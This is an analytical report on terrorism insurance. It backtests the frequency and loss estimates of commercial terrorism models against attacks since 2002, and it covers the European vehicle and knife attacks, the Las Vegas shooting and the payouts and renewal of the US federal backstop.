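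In early 2005, RMS raised its estimate of average annual terrorism losses in the United States by 25% from the year before (Ha, *RMS*, 2005). It expected more small attacks and higher workers' compensation costs, but a lower chance of a $100 billion event. That September, according to Insurance Journal's *RMS Model Shows Increased Risk of Extreme U.S. Terrorism Losses* (2005), the firm's estimate of the risk of extreme events over the next five years had risen, while its estimate of the risk of any attack on American soil had fallen slightly. The two statements may cover different periods, but nobody outside the firm can tell whether they conflict without the underlying probabilities.

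RMS then analysed the federal backstop for the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation. Insurance Journal's *RMS* (2006) reports that if an attack occurred, there was less than a 10% chance that it would cost insurers more than about $30 billion, the level at which the backstop would begin to pay substantially. RMS also thought the near-term risk in the United States had fallen since 2002, mainly because of better security.

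AIR lowered its estimates in October 2011, projecting less frequent and less severe attacks because al-Qaeda and its allies had become less able to organise large operations in the United States (AIR Worldwide, 2011). Five years later it raised its estimate of how often attacks would occur, but still left out shootings because they seldom damage property (AIR Worldwide, 2016).

The most explicit projections came in December 2013, while Congress was debating whether to renew the backstop. RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk* estimated that large-scale attacks would succeed once a generation or less often. At return periods of 100 to 500 years, it described terrorism losses, before policy terms, as comparable to those from severe winter storms and thunderstorms. The paper also gave scenario losses, which have no published probabilities.

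| RMS scenario, 2013 | Property loss ($ billion) | Workers' compensation ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-kiloton nuclear bomb, Chicago | 323 | 207 | 530 |
| 1-kiloton nuclear bomb, Los Angeles | 163 | 67 | 230 |
| Large anthrax release, Philadelphia | 125 | 91 | 216 |
| Sabotage of a nuclear plant, Illinois | 146 | 2 | 148 |
| Large dirty bomb, New York | 127 | 0.1 | 127 |
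| Large sarin release, New York | 12 | 5 | 17 |

RMS calculates that the worst of these attacks, the Chicago bomb, would use up 88% of the surplus of the American property and casualty industry. Surplus is the capital insurers hold beyond their expected claims, and it was then about $600 billion. But according to the same paper, terrorism policies almost always exclude these weapons. If the exclusions held, insurers would owe mainly the $207 billion in workers' compensation for the Chicago bomb, about 35% of the surplus, and perhaps some fire claims. They would owe almost nothing for the dirty bomb. The totals show how much damage such attacks could do, but they overstate insured losses unless courts or legislators set the exclusions aside.

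Modeled losses from conventional bombs are far smaller. AIR Worldwide (2006) put the loss from a six-ton truck bomb in Midtown Manhattan at $3.5 billion for property and $4.5 billion for workers' compensation. A six-ton bomb may be unusually large. RMS's *Terrorism Risk in the Post-9/11 Era* (2011) counts almost 2,000 vehicle bombs worldwide since 2001, the largest equivalent to about two tons of TNT. If those bombs are a fair sample, the rule of three implies that fewer than about one in 700 would be larger than two tons.

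### Insured losses since 2002

No comparable yearly figures exist for the whole period, but the main attacks that the authorities failed to stop are well known. The table adds the Madrid bombings to RMS's lists for the United States and Britain.

| Date | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | Shoe bomb on an airliner bound for the United States | Bomb failed |
| March 2004 | Commuter trains, Madrid | Nearly 200 killed |
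| July 7, 2005 | Public transport, London | 52 killed |
| July 21, 2005 | Public transport, London | Bombs failed |
| June 2007 | Car bomb outside a London nightclub | Bomb failed |
| December 2009 | Underwear bomb on an airliner bound for the United States | Bomb failed |
| May 2010 | Car bomb, Times Square, New York | Bomb failed |
| April 2013 | Boston Marathon | Three killed |

Neither the Madrid nor the London bombings appear in Mitchell and Silke's list of the ten costliest terrorist attacks for insurers, which draws on sources from 2002 to 2007. The smallest loss on the list is $140 million (in 2005 dollars) for property damage and business interruption, so the bombings in each city must have cost insurers less than that. In 2011 Hartwig told Insurance Journal that the federal backstop "hasn't cost the government a dime". In 2016 RMS called worldwide insurance payouts for terrorism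 since 2001 "negligible", although hundreds of attacks occurred every year.

Two car bombs missing from the table damaged more buildings than any attack listed in it. The Basque separatist group ETA destroyed a car park at Madrid airport in December 2006, and the far-right extremist Anders Breivik bombed the government quarter in Oslo in July 2011. In Spain a state scheme pays terrorism claims, so private insurers would have been largely protected from the Madrid loss. More recently, deadly attacks have become less likely to damage property. Britain's threat level of "substantial" means an attack is likely, but Pool Re's *2024 Annual Threat Report* (2025) counted only one confirmed attack in the country in 2024, up to December 12.

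The Congressional Budget Office's projection is the easiest to compare with an outcome. The office projected that extending the backstop to the end of 2007 would cost the government $1.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal, but warned that there was "no reliable way to predict" the damage in a particular year. The government paid nothing, but the $1.5 billion was an average across possible outcomes. If an attack large enough to trigger payments would have cost the government $20 billion, the projection implied only a 7.5% chance of one in those two years. Even if the projection was right, the government was therefore about 12 times as likely to pay nothing as to pay something.

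### Evidence from foiled plots

RMS counts 30 major plots in the United States that led to convictions in the decade after September 11. Before the Boston bombing, three major plotters got past the authorities, but their bombs all failed. If each bomb had a 50% chance of working, the chance that all three would fail was 12.5%. Luck therefore probably explains part of the quiet period, and a model that projected one or two successful attacks over the decade would not have been unreasonable.

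Had they succeeded, those attacks would still have cost insurers far less than September 11. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which destroyed a Boeing 747, cost them $152 million in 2005 dollars, excluding liability. Losing two more airliners might have cost a few hundred million dollars for the aircraft and other property, and a car bomb in Times Square perhaps more. The near misses suggest that moderate attacks could easily have been more frequent, but they provide little evidence about the $30 billion attacks that make up much of the modelled risk.

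In Western Europe, RMS counted about four large jihadist plots a year after 2001, or roughly 40 in a decade. Madrid and the first London attack succeeded, which implies a success rate of about 5%. The true rate could be higher, because police arrest some people who would never have carried out an attack, or lower, because they also stop plots that never become public. Ulrich told Congress that the number of undisclosed attempts was among the classified facts that would most help modellers.

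Even the published counts of planned attacks on the United States vary. Hartwig spoke in 2011 of at least a dozen, Kinghorn (2021), writing for AIR, gives more than 20, and a New York State study that AIR used gives 32. If three plots got past the authorities, the success rate was 25% by the lowest count and 9% by the highest. These rates would produce attack frequencies that differ almost threefold for the same number of future plots.

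RMS says it compared its modelled frequency with the convictions, allowing for near misses and technical failures, and found close agreement, but its paper publishes neither the modelled frequency nor the one calculated from the plots. RMS also updates its model every year using recent plots, so agreement after a decade doesn't show that the 2002 edition was right. New York and Washington account for 46% of RMS's average annual loss, and Kinghorn reports that most of the plots targeted those two cities. RMS uses past plots to rank cities as likely targets, however, so this agreement isn't independent evidence either.

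RMS and AIR both allow for foiled plots, so good security does not by itself excuse a projection that was too high. The modelled frequency of successful attacks would be too high if the police stopped more attacks than the modellers expected or if there were fewer plotters than they expected. The cause matters for future losses, because a lack of plotters might last for years, whereas security can weaken quickly if governments cut budgets or attackers find a method the police don't know.

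RMS goes further and argues that a successful attack prompts such a strong response that a series of attacks in the same year is extremely unlikely. One case on its own list is difficult for this argument. On July 21, 2005, two weeks after the first London bombings, another group carried bombs onto the city's transport system, and more people would have died if the bombs had not failed.

### What the quiet years can show

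RMS and AIR attributed their downward revisions to better security and weaker terrorist groups, so the earlier, higher frequencies could have been right when the firms published them. AIR's increase in 2016 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that modellers were gradually correcting an exaggeration. The revisions don't show which estimates were accurate.

The loss record can hardly settle how likely very large attacks are. A period without one from 2002 to 2026 is only about twice as likely if the yearly chance is 1 in 100 as it is if the chance is 1 in 25, which is one reading of "once a generation".

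Total losses are even less informative. RMS reports that the usual measure of uncertainty in its terrorism model is almost six times the average annual loss, which presumably means that the standard deviation of a year's loss is about that large. Over 25 independent years, the expected total would be 25 times the average annual loss and its standard deviation about 30 times, so a total of zero would be less than one standard deviation below the expected total. The total would be two standard deviations below only after about 144 years without a loss.

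This uncertainty makes another RMS claim hard to accept. Ulrich told Congress that the frequency of successful terrorist attacks was less uncertain than that of hurricane landfalls, because security services limit the number of attacks in a year. The yearly number of attacks does vary less, since it is almost always zero or one, but insurers need to know the average rate. A century of about 170 hurricane landfalls fixes the average hurricane rate to within roughly 15%, while one attack on the scale of September 11 is consistent with a very wide range of rates.

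The record is more useful for moderate bombs. Seven attacks in the United States and Britain from 1992 to 2001, including September 11, each cost insurers more than $140 million in 2005 dollars. None did from 2002 to 2013. At the earlier rate, the chance of 12 years without one would be about 1 in 4,000, so the rate almost certainly fell. Four of the seven were IRA bombs, and the IRA had ended its campaign. For the three American attacks alone, the chance of such a gap is 3%, though starting the count in 1992 makes the earlier rate look unusually high. The 12-year gap is enough to reject any model that gave the two countries together a yearly chance of such a loss above about 22%.

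Moderate bombings therefore appear to have been less common than in the 1990s, partly because of effective policing, but the frequency of catastrophic attacks is largely unknown. The projections plausibly got the frequency of attacks wrong, but nobody can measure any such error from public data.

### Forecasts made outside insurance

Three forecasts by people outside insurance gave clearer probabilities and deadlines. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar published a survey of experts on weapons proliferation. On average, they gave a 16% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five years and 29% within ten. No such attack had occurred by 2015, an outcome that had a 71% chance under the experts' ten-year estimate. It would have had a 99% chance under an estimate of 1%, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.4.

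*World at Risk*, published in December 2008 by a commission that Congress had set up to study weapons of mass destruction, said that terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively. No terrorist group carried out a mass-casualty nuclear or biological attack in that period. The largest chemical attack, with sarin near Damascus in August 2013, was widely attributed to the Syrian government. The forecast did worse than that of Lugar's experts because it gave a probability above 50%. But it is harder to judge, since its defenders can say that governments acted, and the commission didn't define how much action would have been enough.

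Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, used statistics instead of expert opinion. They fitted three heavy-tailed curves to the death tolls of terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968 and calculated the chance that at least one attack in 2012–2021 would be as deadly as September 11. Depending on the curve, the chance was 19% to 46% if about 2,000 deadly attacks occurred each year, and 64% to 94% if 10,000 did.

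No single attack in that decade reached the September 11 toll. The deadliest in most accounts, Islamic State's massacre of Iraqi cadets near Tikrit in 2014, killed up to 1,700 people. The forecast's highest figure for 2,000 attacks a year left a 54% chance that no attack would reach the September 11 toll. But the Global Terrorism Database, which may count more broadly, recorded well over 2,000 deadly attacks in most of those years. Using the actual number of attacks, the method would have given a higher probability of an attack that large, making its absence more surprising. That probability may rise less with the number of attacks than the method assumes, since most of the increase in attacks came from insurgencies in a few countries.

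These forecasts concern deaths or the use of a weapon anywhere in the world, so they do not test the insurance models directly. All three put substantial probabilities on events that did not happen, which is mild evidence that people overestimated the risk of catastrophic terrorism after 2001. The forecasts are not independent, because one attack could have fulfilled more than one of them.

### Independent tests of the models

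Vendors have tested their damage calculations more thoroughly than their attack frequencies. Kinghorn reports that AIR checked its 2021 model against the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Oklahoma City and Boston bombings, and a blast the size of the 2020 Beirut port explosion. The modelled extent of damage in Beirut matched observations, even though that blast was much larger than any conventional bomb in the model. Chris Folkman of RMS told PropertyCasualty360 that his firm had also validated its modelled bomb damage against historical explosions.

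No comparable public test exists for frequency. Mitchell and Silke found a "dearth of academic literature" on how well the commercial models perform, and had to describe them from the vendors' technical documents. They suspect that insurers have not demanded better models because few insurers understand terrorism well and there have been few large losses since 2001. They planned to run all three models on one standard set of insured properties and compare the results with actual losses. Perspectives on Terrorism, which published their article, lists no later article by Mitchell.

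In November 2025 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the advisory firm Blackthorn argued that a changing threat had undermined assumptions behind terrorism scenarios and prices (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2025, *Deterministic models key for reinsurers to secure better-informed terror strategies*). The broker Marsh reported in 2026 that terrorists had moved from organised attacks on property to dispersed attacks with simpler methods (Actuarial Post, *Insurance market remains resilient as terrorism risk evolves*). Because of this shift, a model can estimate the frequency of truck bombs correctly and still miss much of the risk.

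## Vehicle, gun and knife attacks in Europe, 2015–2017

Between November 2015 and August 2017, Islamist attackers killed about 310 people in eight attacks on Western European cities, using rifles, knives, ordinary vehicles and bombs small enough to carry. The two most widely used terrorism models, from RMS and AIR, concentrated on vehicle bombs and larger weapons. The attacks therefore show what the models' simulated events left out, and whether the omissions cost insurers money.

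### Attack types in the three models

Mitchell and Silke compared the weapons listed in the vendors' technical documents. Bomb sizes are in kilograms of TNT or its equivalent.

| | Sunstone | RMS | Touchstone (AIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs | Under 25 to 10,000 kg | 272 to 10,000 kg | 226 to 23,000 kg |
| Shootings | Lone gunman to team assault | None | None |
| Vehicles as weapons | Truck, ship, large aircraft | Large aircraft | Large or small aircraft |
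| Fire | Arson attacks | Tanker with 34,000 litres of petrol | None |
| Date of document | 2014 | 2012 | 2016 and 2021 |

Sunstone also includes knife attacks. Towers Watson, which then owned the model, launched it in April 2013 with a focus on attacks smaller than multi-billion-dollar jihadist ones (Sclafane, 2013, *Towers Watson Looks Beyond Jihadi Terrorism with New Risk Model*). The RMS and Touchstone lists start with bombs that would probably need a vehicle.

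The RMS and Sunstone documents predate all eight attacks, so they are suitable for a backtest. Not all of AIR's documents do, but its 2016 edition left out shootings, and an earlier edition probably did too.

The models also differ in the places they cover. In 2012 RMS listed targets in 18 countries but gave attack probabilities for only seven. Its probabilities for Western Europe covered London, Dublin, Copenhagen, Rome, Milan and the Vatican. Touchstone gives probabilities only for the United States and can run only scenarios elsewhere.

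### The eight attacks

The death tolls below exclude the attackers, and the figure for Barcelona includes a related attack in Cambrils.

| Date | Place | Weapons | Deaths | City in RMS's 2012 model | Could Sunstone generate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Paris | Rifles, suicide vests | 130 | Scenarios only | Yes |
| March 2016 | Brussels | Suitcase bombs | 32 | Scenarios only | Yes |
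| July 2016 | Nice | Truck | 86 | No | Yes |
| December 2016 | Berlin | Truck | 12 | Scenarios only | Yes |
| March 2017 | Westminster, London | Car, knives | 5 | Yes | Approximately |
| May 2017 | Manchester | Backpack bomb | 22 | No | Yes |
| June 2017 | London Bridge | Van, knives | 8 | Yes | Approximately |
| August 2017 | Barcelona | Van | 16 | No | Approximately |

Neither RMS's 2012 model nor Touchstone could have generated any of the eight attacks, so they were missing events for both. Adding the weapons used would not have been enough, because RMS had attack probabilities for only one of the seven cities and Touchstone had none for Europe. Sunstone could have generated all eight, although its list of weapons includes trucks but not cars or vans.

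The law firm Pinsent Masons argues that such attacks would have been "completely unforeseeable" in 1993, when British insurers and the government set up the terrorism reinsurer Pool Re. That may be true, but by 2014, two years before the Nice attack, Sunstone's developers had listed truck attacks.

Sunstone included vehicle attacks but probably gave them far too low a frequency, because it scores past attacks and Western Europe had seen few vehicle attacks by 2014. The other two models lacked these events. Under Sunstone's method, a kind of attack that has never occurred in a region would score zero, and the analysts' adjustment of up to 20% would leave it at zero. The developers must make an exception somewhere, because Sunstone includes nuclear bombs, which no terrorist has used.

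The Barcelona attackers had planned to use vehicle bombs, which are closer to the attacks that RMS and AIR model. The house south of the city where they were making the explosives blew up the night before the attack, so they used the van instead. The absence of large bombs in these years was therefore partly luck.

Pool Re's *Terrorism Frequency Report* (2019) counts 65 Islamist attacks in Western Europe after mid-2014, when Islamic State urged its followers to attack with whatever they had. Half used simple methods such as vehicles and knives. Almost 40% took place in urban areas with fewer than a million inhabitants, whereas the RMS model concentrates its targets in major cities.

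### Later changes to the models

RMS changed its model after the attacks, making "armed attack" more likely and conventional bombs less likely in the version released in July 2018 (RMS, 2018). It also added Brussels, with 228 targets and 2,845 events, more than two years after the bombings there. Woo (2018), the model's chief architect, describes the update in *Terrorism Modeling* as reflecting a shift to guns, knives, improvised explosives and vehicle ramming. Mitchell and Silke's 2023 finding that only Sunstone included shootings and truck attacks was probably out of date when published, because it relied on a 2012 RMS document. It is less clear that the RMS model simulates vehicle ramming, because the company's announcement doesn't mention it.

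RMS left the overall frequency of attacks unchanged in the countries it already covered. If a model keeps the same number of attacks but makes more of them shootings, its average loss falls. Suppose a model has one successful attack every five years, and each bombing causes a $500 million loss and each shooting a $5 million loss. The average annual loss is about $80 million if 80% of attacks are bombings and about $60 million if 60% are. So a wave of deadly attacks could have lowered the modelled property loss, which would have been reasonable if attackers had switched from large bombs.

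RMS released a new version of its terrorism model for property insurance in 2022, with more than two million events and a wider range of attacks. But *Introducing terrorism HD modeling on the Moody's RMS Intelligent Risk Platform* (Winnan) gives only one example of a "smaller" attack, a car bomb.

AIR made no comparable change. It had already noted "an increased reliance on lower-severity weapons" when it updated its model in 2011, but the smallest bomb in AIR Worldwide's 2021 brochure *The AIR Model for Terrorism* is still a quarter of a ton. The only weapon added in 2021 was a ten-ton truck bomb, according to its *Update to Touchstone Re Loss Estimates* (2021). Verisk's current product page, *Terrorism Models*, lists bomb blasts, aircraft crashes and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

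### How far the vendors' reason holds

According to Mitchell and Silke, both RMS and AIR say that bombs under about 200 kg are unlikely to cause catastrophic property losses. RMS's *Managing the Changing Landscape of Terrorism Risk* (2014) says the firm concentrated on attacks "with the potential to threaten the solvency of an insurer".

The physics of explosions supports the vendors. The distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure grows roughly with the cube root of its weight, so a 20 kg bomb produces that pressure over about a sixth of the area that a 272 kg bomb does.

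The property losses from the attacks also support them. Pool Re puts the economic loss from the Brussels Airport bombing at about €200 million, of which only €3 million was property damage. It puts the cost of the Nice attack to the French economy at €300 million and found no evidence of property claims. (Figures in this section are in the money of the time unless stated otherwise.) About two-thirds of the 65 attacks would not have triggered a property policy. Deaths and property losses have little to do with each other. The IRA's 1996 truck bomb in Manchester, for example, killed nobody but cost insurers £400 million, according to RMS's *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020).

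The 2017 bomb killed 22 people and was the last attack for which Pool Re paid claims, according to City AM's *Pool Re*. Pool Re's *Annual Report 2017* (2017) and Pool Re (2026) give almost the same total for the scheme's payouts, so any payments after 2017 were small.

Aircraft are the main exception. In 2001, rebels raided an airport in Sri Lanka and destroyed or damaged 14 aircraft, which cost insurers $439 million in 2005 dollars. Mitchell and Silke's list of the ten costliest attacks also includes the Lockerbie bombing and the dynamiting of three hijacked aircraft in Jordan in 1970. None of these three attacks needed a vehicle bomb. A $439 million loss would not threaten a large insurer, but an insurer that used RMS or Touchstone to judge the risk to parked aircraft would have missed attacks like the Sri Lankan raid.

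The vendors' reason is weaker for business interruption. Pool Re estimates that business interruption at Brussels Airport cost €42 million, 14 times the property damage. After September 11, insured business interruption was only about 1.2 times insured property damage. RMS and Sunstone allow for the area that police close after an explosion, but AIR's Touchstone calculates business interruption from the damage to the building. So even if AIR had added knife attacks, an undamaged shop behind a police cordon would have had a modelled loss of zero.

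### The Borough Market cordon

Three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge on June 3, 2017, and then stabbed people in and around Borough Market, a food market at the bridge's southern end. Police closed the area, and the market did not reopen until June 14. Pool Re says the closure kept out the owners of 153 stalls and cost at least £1.4 million, about £9,000 a stall.

Most traders had two gaps in their insurance. Ordinary commercial policies often covered income lost when an event such as a nearby fire closed the street, even if the policyholder's premises were undamaged. But Steve Coates, Pool Re's chief underwriter, told Intelligent Insurer (2017) that these policies stopped applying once the government declared an event to be terrorism. Separate terrorism cover, which Pool Re reinsured, then took over, but a 1993 Act restricted Pool Re to losses caused by property damage.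 A trader whose property was undamaged could therefore hold both kinds of cover and still be unable to claim for lost income.

Restaurant Online's *Borough Market restaurant left with £50,000 bill following terrorist attack* (2017) reports on Arabica Bar & Kitchen, whose owner had renewed his insurance a few weeks before the attack. The policy covered business interruption but not terrorism, and the insurer refused to pay. The owner kept paying his 39 staff and put the cost at £50,000.

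Pool Re believes that few, if any, of the businesses affected by the London Bridge attack had terrorism cover. But Borough Market's managing director said that some did and were waiting for payment, according to Howard Kennedy's *Borough Market waits for classification of London Bridge attacks as terrorism*. Pool Re can pay only after the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism. The Treasury did so on June 28, more than three weeks after the attack, according to Mondaq's *Terrorism cover for property damage and BI claims*.

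Long delays are hard on small firms. Researchers working for Pool Re interviewed more than 50 businesses affected by the Manchester bombing. Some owners said a few days' closure could "send them under", and some had thought they were covered until their insurer told them they were not.

Insurers had read their policies correctly, but policyholders had misunderstood their cover. The models' omission of small attacks cost insurers little because the policies did not cover most of the losses.

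Parliament changed the law in February 2019, and Pool Re extended its cover to two kinds of loss without property damage. Denial of access applies when a business cannot reach its premises or can do so only with difficulty. Loss of attraction applies when fewer customers come because of an attack in the immediate vicinity. The extension includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks but excludes those carried out by remote digital means. Insurers can choose whether to offer it, and it applies only as far as the customer's business interruption policy does.

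Some losses remain uninsured. Tourism revenue in the Paris region fell by 6.1% in the year after the November 2015 attacks, and most of the affected hotels would not have been in the immediate vicinity of an attack. Woo also doubted that insurers could easily cover an attack like the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, because nobody could say how long the clean-up would take.

An early claim followed a knife attack at London Bridge in November 2019. A restaurant group with a branch in Borough Market lost £25,000 of expected revenue, and its terrorism policy paid out, according to its broker in Howden's *Terrorism insurance pays out*.

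But few firms buy the cover. The Federation of Small Businesses put the share with terrorism insurance at about 10%, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association's *Terrorism Insurance Guide* (2022) puts it below 3%. If 3% of the £1.4 million lost at Borough Market had been insured under the new terms, insurers would have paid £42,000. A model of the new cover therefore needs both a list of small attacks and a realistic estimate of how many firms buy the cover.

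### The Las Vegas shooting

On October 1, 2017, a gunman fired from a room in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas into the crowd at an outdoor concert. He killed 58 people by the count at the time, and more than 850 were injured. Victims sued the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts. A judge approved an $800 million settlement in 2020, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020). Insurers paid $751 million, and MGM paid the other $49 million.

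American prices rose by about a third between 2005 and 2020, so the insured loss of $751 million is roughly $570 million in 2005 dollars. That would put the shooting sixth among the ten costliest terrorist attacks, although Mitchell and Silke's list excludes liability claims. The insured loss would probably have been higher if MGM had bought more insurance, because $751 million was all the cover it had, according to Security Magazine.

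The money came from liability insurance rather than terrorism cover. The FBI found no clear motive for the shooting, and the US Treasury never certified it as an act of terrorism. The federal backstop pays only for certified acts. MGM at first argued that the SAFETY Act, a federal law that encourages the use of anti-terrorism technology, protected it from liability. It later settled without admitting liability.

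The Las Vegas shooting is the strongest evidence against treating small weapons as a minor insurance risk, but it does not contradict the vendors, whose claim was about property. According to Mitchell and Silke, the models calculate losses from property damage, business interruption and human injury. The amount a hotel owes guests who sue also depends on whether its security was adequate, how many victims join the case and how much cover it bought. Sunstone could have simulated the gunman, but its users would have had to estimate those last three factors themselves.

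## Government terrorism insurance schemes and what they have paid

The US government paid nothing towards the Las Vegas claims because the Treasury never certified the shooting as terrorism. Britain, France, Germany, Spain and Australia also have schemes in which the state shares or guarantees insurers' terrorism losses. Most of these schemes have paid little or nothing since 2001. These low payouts don't necessarily show that terrorism models overstate the risk, because each scheme has its own rules about which attacks count and how large a loss must be before it pays.

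### The US programme

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. Customers may decline it, except in workers' compensation. In return, the government reimburses part of insurers' losses after an attack and charges them no premium in advance. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the current terms.

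The Treasury Secretary must first certify the attack, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The attackers must have meant to coerce the population or influence the government, and the attack must have caused at least $5 million of property and casualty losses. The government then pays only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed the programme's trigger of $200 million in the year. Each insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums from the types of commercial insurance in the programme. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the losses and the insurer 20%. Neither owes anything for losses above $100 billion in a year.

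The cap matters mainly for nuclear and biological attacks. The Treasury cites an RMS estimate that such an attack could cause losses of up to $625 billion, and the cap would leave 84% of that uninsured.

From 2003 to 2025, insurers earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism cover. Captives, which are insurers that companies own to insure themselves, earned another $13.1 billion. The government has paid no claims, but the premiums are not necessarily excessive. The Treasury estimates the insured loss from September 11 at $59 billion in 2024 dollars, so one more attack of that size would cost nearly as much as the $64.1 billion that insurers other than captives have collected.

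### A $10 billion attack

This example assumes the Treasury certifies a 2026 attack with an insured loss of $10 billion. The insurers are invented, but the terms are real. Figures are in billions of dollars.

| Insurer | Premiums, 2025 | Deductible | Loss | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
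| All others | Large | Not reached | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 10 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

Insurer A bears its $1 billion deductible and a fifth of the remaining $3 billion. Insurer C loses $2 billion but gets nothing from the government because it is a large company with a $4 billion deductible.

The Treasury would then recover more than it spent. If the industry's own payments are below a set amount, $58.7 billion in 2026, the Treasury must collect 140% of its spending through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those without terrorism cover. In this example the surcharge would raise $4.48 billion, or 1.4% of the $327 billion that policyholders paid in 2025 for the types of insurance in the programme, leaving the government $1.28 billion ahead.

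How much the government pays depends on which insurers covered the damaged buildings. If insurer A had covered them all, the government would pay $7.2 billion. If all insurers shared the loss in proportion to their premiums, each would lose about 3% of its premiums, far below its deductible, and the government would pay nothing. Even with a model that predicted the $10 billion loss exactly, the government would therefore have little idea of how much it would pay.

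Every year the Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. In the 2025 exercise, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, would have cost them $1.5 billion, of which the government would have paid $281 million, almost all of it to captive insurers. The 2026 exercise combined a physical attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with damage to the cloud services they support. Insurers reported losses of $14.6 billion, 88% of them from cyber insurance, and the government would have paid $4.8 billion. The Treasury did not ask small insurers to take part in either exercise.

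### Why the Treasury never certified the Boston bombing

The two bombs at the Boston Marathon in April 2013 were small and did little damage to buildings. Massachusetts insurers had reported 207 property and casualty claims by late January 2014, according to Insurance Journal's *Treasury Hasn’t Determined Boston Bombing Was ‘Act of Terrorism’ Under TRIA* (2014). The state's insurance commissioner put the claims at $1.9 million in April 2014, the law blog InsureReinsure reports, and Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing* gives about $2.5 million. Both figures are at most about half the $5 million that certification requires. The programme does not cover health insurance, which pays for treating the injured.

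According to Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Bombing Insurance Claims* (2023), the Treasury reviewed the attack internally but did not announce the review or its result. In its last public statement on the attack, in September 2014, the Treasury said only that the Secretary had not determined that an act of terrorism had occurred under the law. The law set no deadline for a decision.

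The lack of certification hurt some policyholders and helped others. WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, reports that one business owner with terrorism cover lost a $9,000 claim because the attack was uncertified, and then cancelled the cover. But many owners had declined terrorism cover, and their ordinary policies generally excluded certified acts. A lawyer told Risk & Insurance that the Treasury's inaction helped these owners, since certification would have let insurers use the exclusion.

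In 2021 the Treasury clarified that the $5 million test is based on the size of the event, so losses that policyholders bear themselves because of deductibles or exclusions also count. Either Boston total may omit such losses.

The insured loss from the Las Vegas shooting was more than five times the 2017 trigger of $140 million. But because the gunman's motive was unknown, the Treasury could not easily have found that he meant to coerce the public or influence the government.

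### Official cost estimates at past renewals

Congress has renewed the programme four times. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the two-year extension of 2005 would cost $1.5 billion over ten years, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2006). The estimate covered ten years because the government would still be paying claims long after an attack. For the seven-year extension of 2007, CBO projected $7.7 billion of spending and a net cost of about $1 billion after surcharges, according to its *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*, published shortly after the programme lapsed at the end of 2014.

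The next renewal, for six years, was expected to reduce the deficit. CBO projected that the final version of the 2014 bill would increase spending by $3.0 billion and revenue by $3.5 billion over ten years. Congress did not pass that bill before the programme lapsed, but renewed it in January 2015 on very similar terms. CBO still expects a net saving for the current period, which began in 2021, because after all but the most exceptional attacks the surcharge would bring in more than the government had paid out (Beider and Torregrosa 2020, *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*).

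Actual spending and revenue were zero in all of these periods. The 2007 estimate was therefore $7.7 billion too high for spending but only about $1 billion too high for net cost. The estimated savings have not occurred either, because the government can collect the surcharge only after it has paid for an attack.

CBO's estimates fell between 2007 and 2014 partly because it had lowered its expected losses, as some commercial modellers had, and partly because the 2014 bill made insurers pay more of each loss. The bill raised the amount up to which the government must recover its spending, from $27.5 billion to about $50 billion.

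CBO's estimate of the total insured loss that the programme would cover, before that loss is divided up, is more useful for testing. The estimate was about $2.1 billion for 2015, rising with the economy, and is in effect a published average annual loss for terrorism in the United States. It implies at least $23 billion of losses over the 11 years from 2015 to 2025. Certified losses were zero, and adding the Las Vegas shooting would bring the total to only about 3% of the projection. The Treasury's certification decisions therefore explain very little of the shortfall.

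Most of the shortfall may be due to chance. If the $2.1 billion came entirely from attacks costing $40 billion each, their yearly probability would be about 5%, and there would be a 55% chance of 11 years without one. If it came entirely from $10 billion attacks, their yearly probability would be 21%, and the chance of 11 years without one would be only 7%. CBO says its figure includes highly unlikely catastrophic attacks, which suggests the first case is closer to the truth. If so, 11 years without such an attack is weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

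Policyholders paid $3.65 billion for terrorism cover in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*. That is about 1.7 times this estimate of the expected loss for 2015. A margin of that size is not surprising for a rare risk, because premiums also have to pay for expenses, reinsurance and the capital that insurers hold against a large attack.

### The renewal due by the end of 2027

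The programme expires on December 31, 2027. On June 29, 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034. The House bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million from 2029, according to *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026) in the property industry's Roundtable Weekly. The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on September 28. The two bills differ, so Congress still has to agree on a single text, according to Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026).

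Insurers want a decision this year because a one-year policy that starts after January 1, 2027 will run past the expiry date. Their trade association told the Treasury that insurers will start excluding terrorism from such policies.

The lapse of less than two weeks at the end of 2014 gives some idea of the consequences. Senator Crapo's office, which supports renewal, says that exclusions already on file with state regulators took effect automatically and ended terrorism cover at once. CBO expected at the time that most policyholders would notice little until their policies came up for renewal during 2015. Both could be right, since owners may not notice that they have lost cover unless there is an attack. An insurer's terrorism model would also have been wrong during the lapse unless someone had updated its policy terms.

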